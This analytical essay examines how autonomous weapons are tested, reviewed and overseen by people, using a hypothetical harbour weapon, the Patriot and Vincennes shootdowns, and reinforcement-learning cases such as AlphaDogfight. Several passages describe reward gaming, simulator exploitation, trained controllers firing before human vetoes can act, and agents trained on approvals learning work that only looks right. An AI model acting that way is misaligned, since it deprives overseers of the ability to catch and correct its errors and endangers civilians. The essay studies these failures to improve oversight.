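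The order could lead to faster approval or to better testing, because it tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted human judgement. Gallego also warned that adversaries might provoke accidents with hastily fielded weapons so that allies would restrict American access to their bases. This plan is much like that of the enemy at the port who tries to get fishermen killed.

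Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, is less worried. He trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is plausible when a weapon misses its targets or breaks down, because its users notice those failures. But they may not notice that a weapon misidentifies fishing boats until it has killed someone.

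Congress may write parts of the process into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on June 10 that would make the review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. The bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang considered the bill's passage uncertain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but would extend the directive to mission planning.

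The repository could be the most useful of these for the fishermen. Suppose the port weapon nearly fires on an unmarked boat ten times for every time it fires on one. With 2 wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters, the navy would wait an average of 500 encounters for the first wrong engagement, but only 50 for the first near miss. This works only if a person recognises the near misses, because software that fills the repository by applying the 2 km rule will record none of them.

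Governments have also discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. But Just Security notes that disagreement over how to define them has hindered progress.

### Reviewers read the results that the formula produced

Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that tests have assessed its performance and reliability. They are unlikely to watch the simulations, so they will mostly rely on a report. Version A's report gives 4 failures per 1,000 encounters but omits the other 2 wrong engagements, which the officials can't discover by reading it carefully. Officials who compare the reports on both versions would still pick Version B, the worse weapon.

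Adding reviewers helps if they look at different things. Four senior officials take part in the two approvals. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of wondering about boats without transponders. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them asks is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

If all four rely on the same briefing, the chance could stay close to 30 per cent. The directive gives them a shared working group that includes members from the legal and testing offices. This probably makes the officials better informed, but it also makes them more likely to overlook the same things.

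A reviewer can ask about the fishing boats without any test results, though. A lawyer who reads "vessel broadcasting an identity signal" in the failure specification may ask which vessels in this harbour don't broadcast one. The harbour master could probably answer in a few minutes. Once the testers add those boats to the formula, Version A's recorded failures rise from 4 to 6 per 1,000, and Version B's from 3 to 8. The navy can then see that A is better than B, but that neither is good.

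A test oracle can't make this correction, because even a panel of officers acting as one judges only the runs that the testers show it. A reviewer can reject the criterion, ask for different encounters or restrict the weapon's use. Suppose the reviewer approves Version A only for hours when most of the fishing fleet is in port, and *s* falls from 0.01 to 0.002. The number of wrong engagements that the original formula would miss is then

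1,000 × 0.002 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.4

That is a fifth of the original number, although the weapon is no better at recognising fishing boats. The restriction works as long as the fishermen keep to their usual hours and the enemy doesn't send boats that look like fishing boats.

The corrected formula will have gaps too. It may leave out swimmers, or people in a life raft that the radar can't detect. A reviewer who knows harbours will find more of these gaps than one who doesn't, so the benefit of review depends heavily on who does it.

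### Twenty small updates

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from the approved version's that the original approval no longer covers it. After the first operational tests, smaller changes are also tested again as the Pentagon's test office directs. The Congressional Research Service says machine learning, for example, could change a weapon enough to require new tests.

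The directive doesn't give a number for how much difference is too much. Suppose the maker issues twenty updates and each adds 0.015 to *r*. None of them looks like a new weapon, but together they raise *r* from 0.2 to 0.5. Version A is now as dangerous to unmarked boats as Version B, and its unrecorded wrong engagements have risen from 2 to 5 per 1,000. Testing every update with the original formula wouldn't show this. Someone would have to compare the current weapon with the approved one, using encounters that include unmarked boats.

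Reviewers can at least read the changes to a fixed-logic weapon. Retraining a learned controller may alter its behaviour in many situations at once, and a lawyer can't tell which ones by reading the new parameters.

The directive also requires proof, before fielding, that programmers can change the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The navy will want that ability once a reviewer has found the problem with the fishing boats. But it also makes other changes easy, and each change makes the original approval less informative.

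The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), the bill on which the Senate committee largely based its text, would make each approval valid for three years. That would eventually expose a slow decline. But a weapon updated monthly would go through 36 versions in that time, and the bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved.

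The directive's rule about new senior reviews covers modified weapons, so it may not apply when the software stays the same but conditions change, such as when an enemy starts hiding among the fishing fleet and *s* rises to 0.5. The directive does require the service to watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. But if the testers respond by applying the original formula to the new traffic, they will see fewer failures than before.

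A change of policy can matter as much as a change of code. The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if nobody intends it to work autonomously, even if it could. Commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but that restriction is an order rather than a technical limit.

### Independence and time

The officials who approve a weapon all work for the department that wants it. This helps in some ways because they understand the military need and will have to deal with the consequences if the weapon kills civilians. But it also exposes them to pressure from commanders who need the weapon soon.

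The Pentagon's operational test office is meant to be more independent of the programmes it evaluates. Under the directive, it approves the operational test plans for major programmes and any others placed under its oversight. When it reviews a plan, it has a good opportunity to ask for unmarked boats in the tests, because there are no reassuring results yet. However, Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

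The Senate text would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. If Congress approved both the new duty and the cut, the office would have more to check with a third of the money. It would probably examine fewer weapons or rely more on tests that the programmes had run themselves. Relying on those tests would save money, but the office would then miss whatever the programmes' formulas left out.

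Lawyers could also have less time in a war. The bill by Coons and Reed would allow an under secretary to postpone the updated legal review of a weapon deployed "in response to real-world conflict". This is understandable, because delay can also lead to deaths. But the enemy is most likely to change the traffic during a war, so that is when a review based on peacetime traffic is least reliable.

### AI developers have reviewers too

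An AI developer could object that none of this is unique to weapons. AI companies write principles for their models, test the models before release and employ people who can delay it. Researchers also correct rewards when they see bad results. The StarCraft designers closed the shield loophole, and Huck and colleagues changed their agent's reward when the agent kept stopping the robot.

The objection is correct that human review doesn't distinguish AI from weapons. Staff who examine a finished model before its release are in much the same position as officials who examine a finished weapon. The staff may know more about the model than the officials know about the weapon, but both have the same problem if their evidence comes from a flawed score. The difference arises during training, when the reward shapes the agent at every update but people check the results only occasionally. The agent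 may learn to exploit a loophole long before anyone notices.

The institutions differ more clearly. A company can rewrite its own principles and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive, but the Pentagon can't repeal the rule of distinction. A company's principles can still restrict how its models are used. According to Liang, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented. It had already decided in January to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If suppliers accept that condition, the Pentagon's own lawyers mainly decide what is lawful, and more depends on their review.

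| Who reviews | What they can block | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers | The purchase or modification of an unlawful weapon, if their superiors follow the advice | Their superiors; the state itself answers under international law |
| Senior officials | Formal development and fielding | The defence secretary and Congress |
| The operational test office | An inadequate test plan, in programmes that it oversees | The defence secretary and Congress |
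| An AI company's reviewers | A release, or a sale to a particular customer, if management agrees | Management; the company answers to its owners, regulators and the courts |

The people who approve a weapon may not be the ones blamed for its mistakes. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command. At the port, an officer on duty might therefore be held responsible for a shot at a fishing boat, even though the testers left such boats out of the formula and the reviewers didn't notice. The navy could make this fairer by having the reviewers sign the list of assumptions behind the tests. Investigators would then know who had accepted the assumption that all civilian vessels broadcast an identity signal.

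## What operators can catch that the formula misses

Even if the testers and the reviewers both overlook the fishing boats, an officer on duty at the port could still stop the weapon from firing on one. In the equation for unrecorded wrong engagements, this is the factor *c*, the share of wrong engagements that people stop in time. The calculations so far have set *c* to 0. If the enemy hides among the fishing fleet, so that *s* is 0.5, and *r* is still 0.2, the equation becomes

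wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters = 100 × (1 − *c*)

If *c* is 0.25, 75 wrong engagements remain, and if it is 0.5, 50 remain. Operators would have to stop 98 per cent of the original 100 to return to the rate of 2 per 1,000 in ordinary traffic.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

People can control a weapon's fire in three ways. They can approve each engagement before the weapon fires, supervise it and veto engagements it would otherwise carry out, or set limits beforehand on where, when and at what it may fire.

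Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise every engagement, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator halts it. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system.

The two modes differ most when the operator is too busy or too confused to do anything. Under approval, the attackers get through. Under a veto, the wrong shots go ahead. (A weapon that needs approval for every shot isn't autonomous under the American definition, so the veto matters more here.)

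For a veto to work, the operator has to see something that the weapon's rules leave out, have time to act on it, have the authority to stop the shot, and doubt the weapon when it is wrong. If each condition holds 90 per cent of the time when the earlier ones hold, then *c*, the chance that the veto works, is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But if the port operator's screen shows only vessels with transponders, *c* will be close to 0 however alert the operator is, because the screen omits the same boats as the failure specification. A camera that shows nets and crew would help more than a second operator at the same screen.

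### How many targets a person can judge

The time condition is the easiest to calculate. If a target is at distance *D* and approaches at speed *v*, and each decision takes *t* seconds, one operator can judge at most

*D* / (*v* × *t*)

targets, rounded down. A missile that flies at 680 metres per second and appears on the radar at 25 km arrives in about 37 seconds. At 12 seconds per decision, the operator can judge 3 missiles. In a raid of 12 that arrive together, at most a quarter get human judgement.

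This is optimistic, because it assumes the operator starts immediately and the defending missiles take no time to reach their targets. If the defending missiles need 10 seconds, the operator can judge only 2 of the 12 missiles. Four operators could in principle share the 12, if they all knew who was responsible for which.

The software could make better use of the operator's time by putting the doubtful targets first, but it would have to identify them. Version B relies on transponders, so it would rank a silent fishing boat among the clear cases.

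Boats allow more time. An attack boat at 40 knots covers about 21 metres per second, so it takes four minutes to cover 5 km, long enough for the operator to make 20 decisions. But if it breaks away from the fishing fleet 500 metres from its target, the operator has 24 seconds, enough for two decisions. By hiding among the fleet, the enemy raises *s* and also leaves the operator less time to respond.

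A fighter pilot sometimes has enough time to check a target's identity, even in crowded skies. According to the RAF, one of its F-35 pilots shot down two drones over Jordan while many American and Israeli aircraft were in the area. The pilot first confirmed the identification with two other British jets.

### Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them.

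One criterion was the lack of a reply to Patriot's electronic identification signal. The Tornado's equipment for replying had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Patriot treated silence as a sign of hostility, much as Version B does at the port.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about what else was in the air. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

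After this, according to Hawley, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's control post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order authorized them to fire, and the first available launcher did. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The officer had the authority to prevent the shot but had forgotten, or never knew, what the order would do.

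These were 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, as Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified targets, but the operators' training didn't cover this. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and only nine engagements of enemy missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board recommended giving operators more control.

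The two shootdowns show that a crew's formal power to veto engagements can provide little protection. *c* may still have been above 0, since crews may have stopped other wrong engagements that nobody investigated. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. In 2013 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

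### The Vincennes crew misread data that were right

The opposite failure occurred in the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system showed an aircraft climbing steadily and broadcasting a civilian code, but the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter.

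The mistake began when an operator picked up a military code. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, which the equipment was still checking because its search area didn't move with the target. Several people then became convinced they were tracking a fighter. One repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the display at that position would have shown it climbing. A senior officer passed the report to the captain without checking another display directly in front of him. The medical experts advising the inquiry thought stress had led the crew to fit the evidence to the attack they expected.

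The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, while also fighting small boats. That is about 18 times the 12 seconds allowed per target in the calculation above, so more time doesn't guarantee a good decision.

The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. It found no negligence, though, and the reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone had led the captain to fire.

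According to the inquiry, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied correct data, and people had to work out the type from it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) instead describes the case as one in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

Some people did reach the right conclusion about the aircraft. An officer on the Vincennes called out that it might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. The captain of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, judged that it was no threat. But the Sides was under the tactical control of the Vincennes, whose captain had the authority to decide.

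The factor *c* accounts only for wrong engagements that operators prevent, but operators who can order shots may also cause them, as the crew of the Vincennes did. If the port's operators can both stop and order shots, the navy should count the fishing boats they fire on by mistake as well as those they save.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Inquiries study the cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often people correct a machine. Experiments can get closer to measuring this. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. After five practice rounds, each participant identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

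In most rounds, participants then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Participants could keep or change their answer.

Overall, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had a predicted 20 per cent chance of switching. This rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

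Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than creating one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3 per cent of cases, against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, practice scores and background in AI.

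The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it hadn't. The public switched at nearly equal rates, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

This is encouraging for military training, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers and the surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials behind it matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

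For the same reason, the 8.3 per cent doesn't mean that cadets would stop about 92 per cent of a weapon's wrong shots. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice didn't count as following it, but at the port that shot would go ahead. Participants also had to form their own view first, whereas an operator with a veto usually sees the weapon's decision first, which probably makes it harder to disagree. The experiment also couldn't test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning.

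### Why *c* changes

The navy can't measure *c* once and put it in the equation as a constant, because the enemy can reduce it by sending more targets. When the raid grows from 12 missiles to 24, the share that one operator can judge falls from a quarter to an eighth. Cheap decoys would have the same effect if they looked real enough to need a decision.

A good weapon can also reduce *c*. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the port, Version A makes 6 wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters in ordinary traffic. Suppose it also fires 200 justified shots, and an operator stops half of the wrong ones but mistakenly vetoes 5 per cent of the justified ones. The operator then makes 3 correct vetoes and 10 mistaken ones, and each mistaken veto may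 let an attack boat through. The operator's superiors could reasonably conclude that the weapon is right more often than the operator, which gives the operator a reason to stop objecting.

When the enemy then moves in among the fishing boats, the weapon is wrong far more often, but the operator has learned not to intervene. A *c* measured in an exercise, where everyone expects trouble, may be much too high in that situation. An American general told Hawley's laboratory that the Patriot operator's problem was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

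The navy could stage wrong engagements without warning during normal duty and count how many the operators stop. If *c* were 0.5, a hundred of these trials would estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. They would also remind operators that the weapon makes mistakes. The Army has done part of this. Hawley reports that Patriot training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators to question the system's classifications. Similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

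### Limits set before the attack

Someone who favours autonomous weapons could reply that people should not be judging each shot. Commanders can think carefully beforehand about where and when the weapon may fire and at what types of target, and the weapon can then apply those limits at machine speed. This makes sense in a heavy missile attack, and even Hawley, who is sceptical about human supervision, accepts that such attacks may require a high degree of automation.

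Suppose the port's commander allows the weapon to fire only on craft moving faster than 30 knots. Few fishing boats go that fast, so *r* might fall from 0.2 to 0.02. With *s* at 0.5 and nobody stopping any shots, the weapon would make 10 wrong engagements per 1,000, compared with 50 with no speed rule and a *c* of 0.5. The rule also works as well against 12 boats as against one.

The Tornado case supports this reply. The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that planners might have routed the jet differently if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were. Neither precaution would have required a better decision in that last minute.

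But a limit is also a formula written in advance, and it can leave out the people it should protect. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, investigators proposed that American ships treat planes flying to or from Iran over the Gulf as harmless only above 25,000 feet, with an exception for small aircraft and helicopters that announced their intentions by radio. Flight 655 was still climbing and had reached only about 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The investigators therefore also wanted airliners to reach 25,000 feet before crossing the water, so the rule would have depended on the airlines' cooperation.

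The enemy can also adapt to limits. Attack boats approaching at 25 knots would be safe from the port weapon, and after the first successful attack the commander would be under pressure to lower the limit. Someone has to notice when a limit no longer suits the traffic. This is a more realistic job for a person than judging a missile in 12 seconds, because the traffic changes over hours or days.

### People oversee AI agents too

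The same methods are available for AI agents. A developer can approve each command before a coding agent runs it, watch the agent and interrupt it, or confine it to a computer where it can do little damage. A proposed change to a program can usually wait for review, and the developer can often undo it later. This makes the developer's task easier in one respect than that of a weapon operator, who can't undo the damage once a shell hits a fishing boat.

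Reviewers can lose that advantage when they have too many actions to check. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and each takes 12 seconds to check, the reviewer needs 3 hours and 20 minutes without a break. After a few hundred harmless actions, the reviewer may start approving them unread, much as the port's operator stops using the veto.

A more important difference arises when developers train the agent on people's approvals. The approvals then become part of the reward function, so training favours whatever people approve, including work that only looks right. The oversight itself may therefore make the agent harder to catch. A fixed-logic weapon doesn't change in response to vetoes, so an operator who has learned to recognise its mistakes can keep catching them until the enemy changes tactics or the maker updates the software.

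## Controllers trained in simulation

In the example so far, engineers have written the port weapon's rules. Suppose the maker instead trains a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulated harbour, with a reward based partly on the failure specification. The specification then shapes what the weapon does, as the damage reward did in StarCraft, and the distinction between judging a weapon and training one no longer holds.

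### A reward for quick kills

Suppose the controller earns 10 points for each attack boat it stops, minus 0.1 for every second the boat survives. It loses 0.5 points for every shot, and another 100 if the shot breaks the 2 km rule. This formula is a reasonable first draft because it encourages speed, saves ammunition and protects every ship it covers.

Now a silent contact appears, with no broadcasting vessel nearby. In the simulator, half of these contacts are attack boats and half are fishing boats. A real harbour sees far fewer attacks, but a designer might well add more because an agent learns little from nights without them. The controller can fire immediately, or it can first spend 10 seconds looking through a camera that always shows which kind of boat it is.

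Firing immediately earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 points on average. Looking first and firing only at attack boats earns 0.5 × (10 − 1 − 0.5) = 4.25. The second row of the table adds a penalty of 1,000 points for killing a fishing crew.

| Average reward | Fire immediately | Look first |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2 km penalty only | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| With a further penalty for killing fishermen | −495.5 | 4.25 |

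Under the original reward, shooting first scores slightly higher than looking, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more common. This can happen even if the controller has no concept of a fisherman.

Suppose training raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.9. In ordinary traffic, the weapon now makes

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 9

unrecorded wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters instead of 2. If an enemy also hides among the fishing fleet and raises *s* to 0.5, the number is

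1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 450

The enemy multiplies the original figure by 50 and the training by 4.5, so together they multiply it by 225.

Training could also lower *c*, the share of wrong engagements that people stop. If the simulator includes an officer who needs 12 seconds to veto a shot, a controller that fires within 11 seconds loses no kills to vetoes, and the bonus for speed also rewards firing sooner. An officer who could stop half of a slower weapon's wrong shots might stop almost none of this controller's.

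The same process can work in the navy's favour. A simulator's programmers know which boats carry fishermen, even when the weapon's sensors can't distinguish them, so they can include the 1,000-point penalty in the reward, provided somebody thinks of the fishing boats before training starts. Training would then favour any clue that separates fishing boats from attack boats, including clues no engineer had thought of. If *r* fell to 0.05, the weapon would make 0.5 unrecorded wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters in ordinary traffic, a quarter as many as the hand-written version.

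### Behaviour that only looks like gaming

Alarming behaviour in a trained controller has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. The controller may be gaming its reward, the behaviour may work only because the simulator is wrong, or the behaviour may be a sound tactic that people dislike.

| Explanation | Example at the port | Score in the real harbour | Remedy |
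|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the reward | Firing at silent boats without looking | Still high | Change the reward |
| Simulator exploitation | Firing from 8 km because the simulated shells ignore wind | Low | Correct the simulator, or forbid such shots |
| A sound but unwelcome tactic | Holding fire until attackers are very close, which alarms the crew but hits more of them | Still high | Possibly none |

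A real-world trial can separate simulator exploitation from gaming and unwelcome tactics, because an exploit's score drops outside the simulator. Gaming and unwelcome tactics both keep scoring well, so people who understand the purpose have to tell them apart by deciding whether they would accept the result.

A behaviour can also have more than one cause. If the simulator contains no fishing boats, every silent contact in training is an attack boat and firing on sight is always right. The controller may then fire at the first real fishing boat it meets. The simulator is at fault, but the original reward would hide the fault even in a real harbour, because it would deduct only the price of the shell when the controller killed a crew.

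### The AlphaDogfight Trials

These explanations were hard to tell apart in the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight teams built programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. In August 2020 the winning program, made by Heron Systems, fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's program won all five rounds and Banger never fired a shot.

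Heron's program, which used reinforcement learning, typically turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against the other programs it scored 213 kills and lost its own aircraft 16 times. Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots to attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The rules prevent accidents, but they also reflect the danger in real combat that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

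Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest, told The Next Web that the program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, and that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed".

The rules of the contest help to explain why a head-on attack paid. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe them. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, in front of its nose. With *d* as the distance in feet, the damage per second was

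(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

which is 0 at 3,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. Two jets that fly straight at each other at 500 miles an hour close at about 1,470 feet per second. They cross the damage zone in about 1.7 seconds, and an attacker with perfect aim does about 0.85 units of damage in that time. The opponent can do the same, so the pass favours whoever aims better.

The programs had a large advantage in aiming. They could correct their controls 50 times per second, and the simulator gave them the opponent's exact position and speed. If the head-on attack depended on that information, it was at least partly simulator exploitation. The same is true if debris would have made the attack suicidal, because the contest scored damage and altitude but had no term for debris.

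The manoeuvre could also have been a sound tactic. A rule that keeps trainees from colliding doesn't show that it is bad in war, and an air force might accept the risk of debris for a cheap aircraft with nobody on board. Peter Singer of New America, an American think tank, suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could serve as sacrificial lambs that draw fire away from human ones. The purpose of such an aircraft may not include returning home.

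Reward gaming is the least convincing explanation, because the contest was about winning dogfights and Heron's program won them. To show that the program gamed its reward, someone would have to show that the contest's purpose included something the score left out, such as survival after the kill. Rerunning the fights with debris and noisy sensors would have tested the other explanations.

The engineer Missy Cummings objected instead that dogfighting is extremely rules-based, and asked people to call her when the AI could consistently tell combatants from non-combatants. The contest had no non-combatants, so the 5 to 0 result is no evidence of whether an AI has the judgement that the port weapon lacks.

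### What the second-placed agent was rewarded for

Pope and colleagues built the program that came second, which also beat an F-16 pilot 5 to 0, and published its reward in detail. The contest's score was too sparse for training, because an untrained agent might never point its nose within a degree of an opponent and so would never receive a reward. They therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, based partly on advice from fighter pilots.

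The agent has two levels. Three policies can fly the aircraft, and a fourth, the selector, chooses among them ten times per second. The control-zone policy tries to get behind the opponent, in a position that is hard for the opponent to escape. The other two are shooters, one aggressive and one conservative.

| Reward term | Control zone | Shooters | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming at the opponent from behind | Yes | No | No |
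| Aiming at the opponent from any direction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closing in from behind | Yes | No | No |
| Having the opponent in the gun's zone, and avoiding the reverse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for flying too low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for getting too close | Only from behind | No | No |

The difference between the first two rows matters most. For the control-zone policy, the position term is about +1 when the agent sits directly behind the opponent and aims at it, and about −1 when the two meet head-on. For the shooters, the corresponding term is

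−(angle / 180)^(4/9)

where the angle is how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent, in degrees. This is 0 for perfect aim, whichever way the opponent is facing. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters consequently learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The penalty for getting too close would not have stopped them even if their reward had included it. Its purpose was to keep the agent from overshooting an opponent it was chasing, and it fades to almost nothing in a head-on pass.

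So anyone who read the reward could have predicted these head-on attacks. The designers also had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recordings of the policies, and they adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied. An agent that does what its reward encourages, with its designers' approval, isn't gaming the reward. This explains the second-placed agent's attacks better than those of the winner, Heron's program, which had its own reward.

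The programmers also saw a sign that such results can be fragile. The same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about one millionth on different graphics processors. These differences accumulated 50 times per second and were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Real sensors have errors far larger than one millionth, though this sensitivity doesn't prove that the agent exploited the simulator.

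### An agent that learned to ram

In a later air-combat study, *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated unmanned aircraft to chase an opponent, lock onto it and fire its only missile. They tried to rule out ramming by giving the agent 800 points if the missile hit and nothing if it brought the opponent down in a collision.

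The trained agent still learned to ram as well as to use the missile. The other reward terms, all zero or negative, suggest why. The agent loses points for its distance from the opponent, for aiming away from it, for flying too high or too low, and for launching the missile. At a distance of 3,000, its maximum lock-on range, it loses 0.3 points per step, or 450 over a run of 1,500 steps. Flying straight at the opponent reduces that loss, and a collision, if it ends the run, stops all further losses.

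The reward was higher for a missile hit than for ramming, so it favoured the right tactic. In Li and colleagues' best runs, their method hit with the missile every time against opponents that flew straight or weaved, and 96.5 per cent of the time against opponents that circled. But withholding a bonus is a weaker deterrent than imposing a penalty. The port controller likewise gets zero reward, rather than a penalty, for killing fishermen, and the table of average rewards shows that this isn't enough to make it look before it fires.

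### Robots that never fell in the simulator

Nobody flew the AlphaDogfight programs against the same opponents with real sensors, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the simulator. Robotics offers better evidence, because researchers can train a controller in one simulator and then run it somewhere else.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published system for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The system replaces the usual physics equations with a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts the robot's next movement from its latest movements and joint commands. The network then uses its own predictions as inputs to predict later movements. Singh rebuilt the system, trained new simulators on ten 20-second recordings of the robot walking, trained walking policies inside them, and ran those policies in a separate physics model.

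The policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes (about one) inside the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model.

Choosing among four of the policies by their simulated scores would have meant rejecting the only one that could walk. The three that could not walk came from rebuilt simulators and scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in the simulators that trained them. The fourth came from the simulator that the original researchers had released, and it scored only 2.07 but fell in just 10 per cent of its physics episodes.

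Much of this is due to the recordings, which contain 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Training then took the policies into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original researchers' own walking policy. The ratio was 1.9 for the policy from the released simulator. A port simulator built from recordings of a quiet harbour would have a similar gap, because the recordings would contain no attacks and perhaps no collisions.

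The physics model is itself a simulation, which Singh built by hand, and the test involved no real robot. It still seems to be a fair test of walking, because the original researchers' policy fell there in only 1 of 80 episodes.

The same audit also turned up reward problems, which looked quite different. One simulator used five predictors and subtracted points when they disagreed. The penalty exceeded any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to end the episode as soon as possible, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. Elsewhere in the audit, a score calculated in the physics model ranked two simulators third and fourth out of nine, although their policies stood still and ignored every command. Those policies did stay upright, but Singh had to introduce a new score that measured walking.

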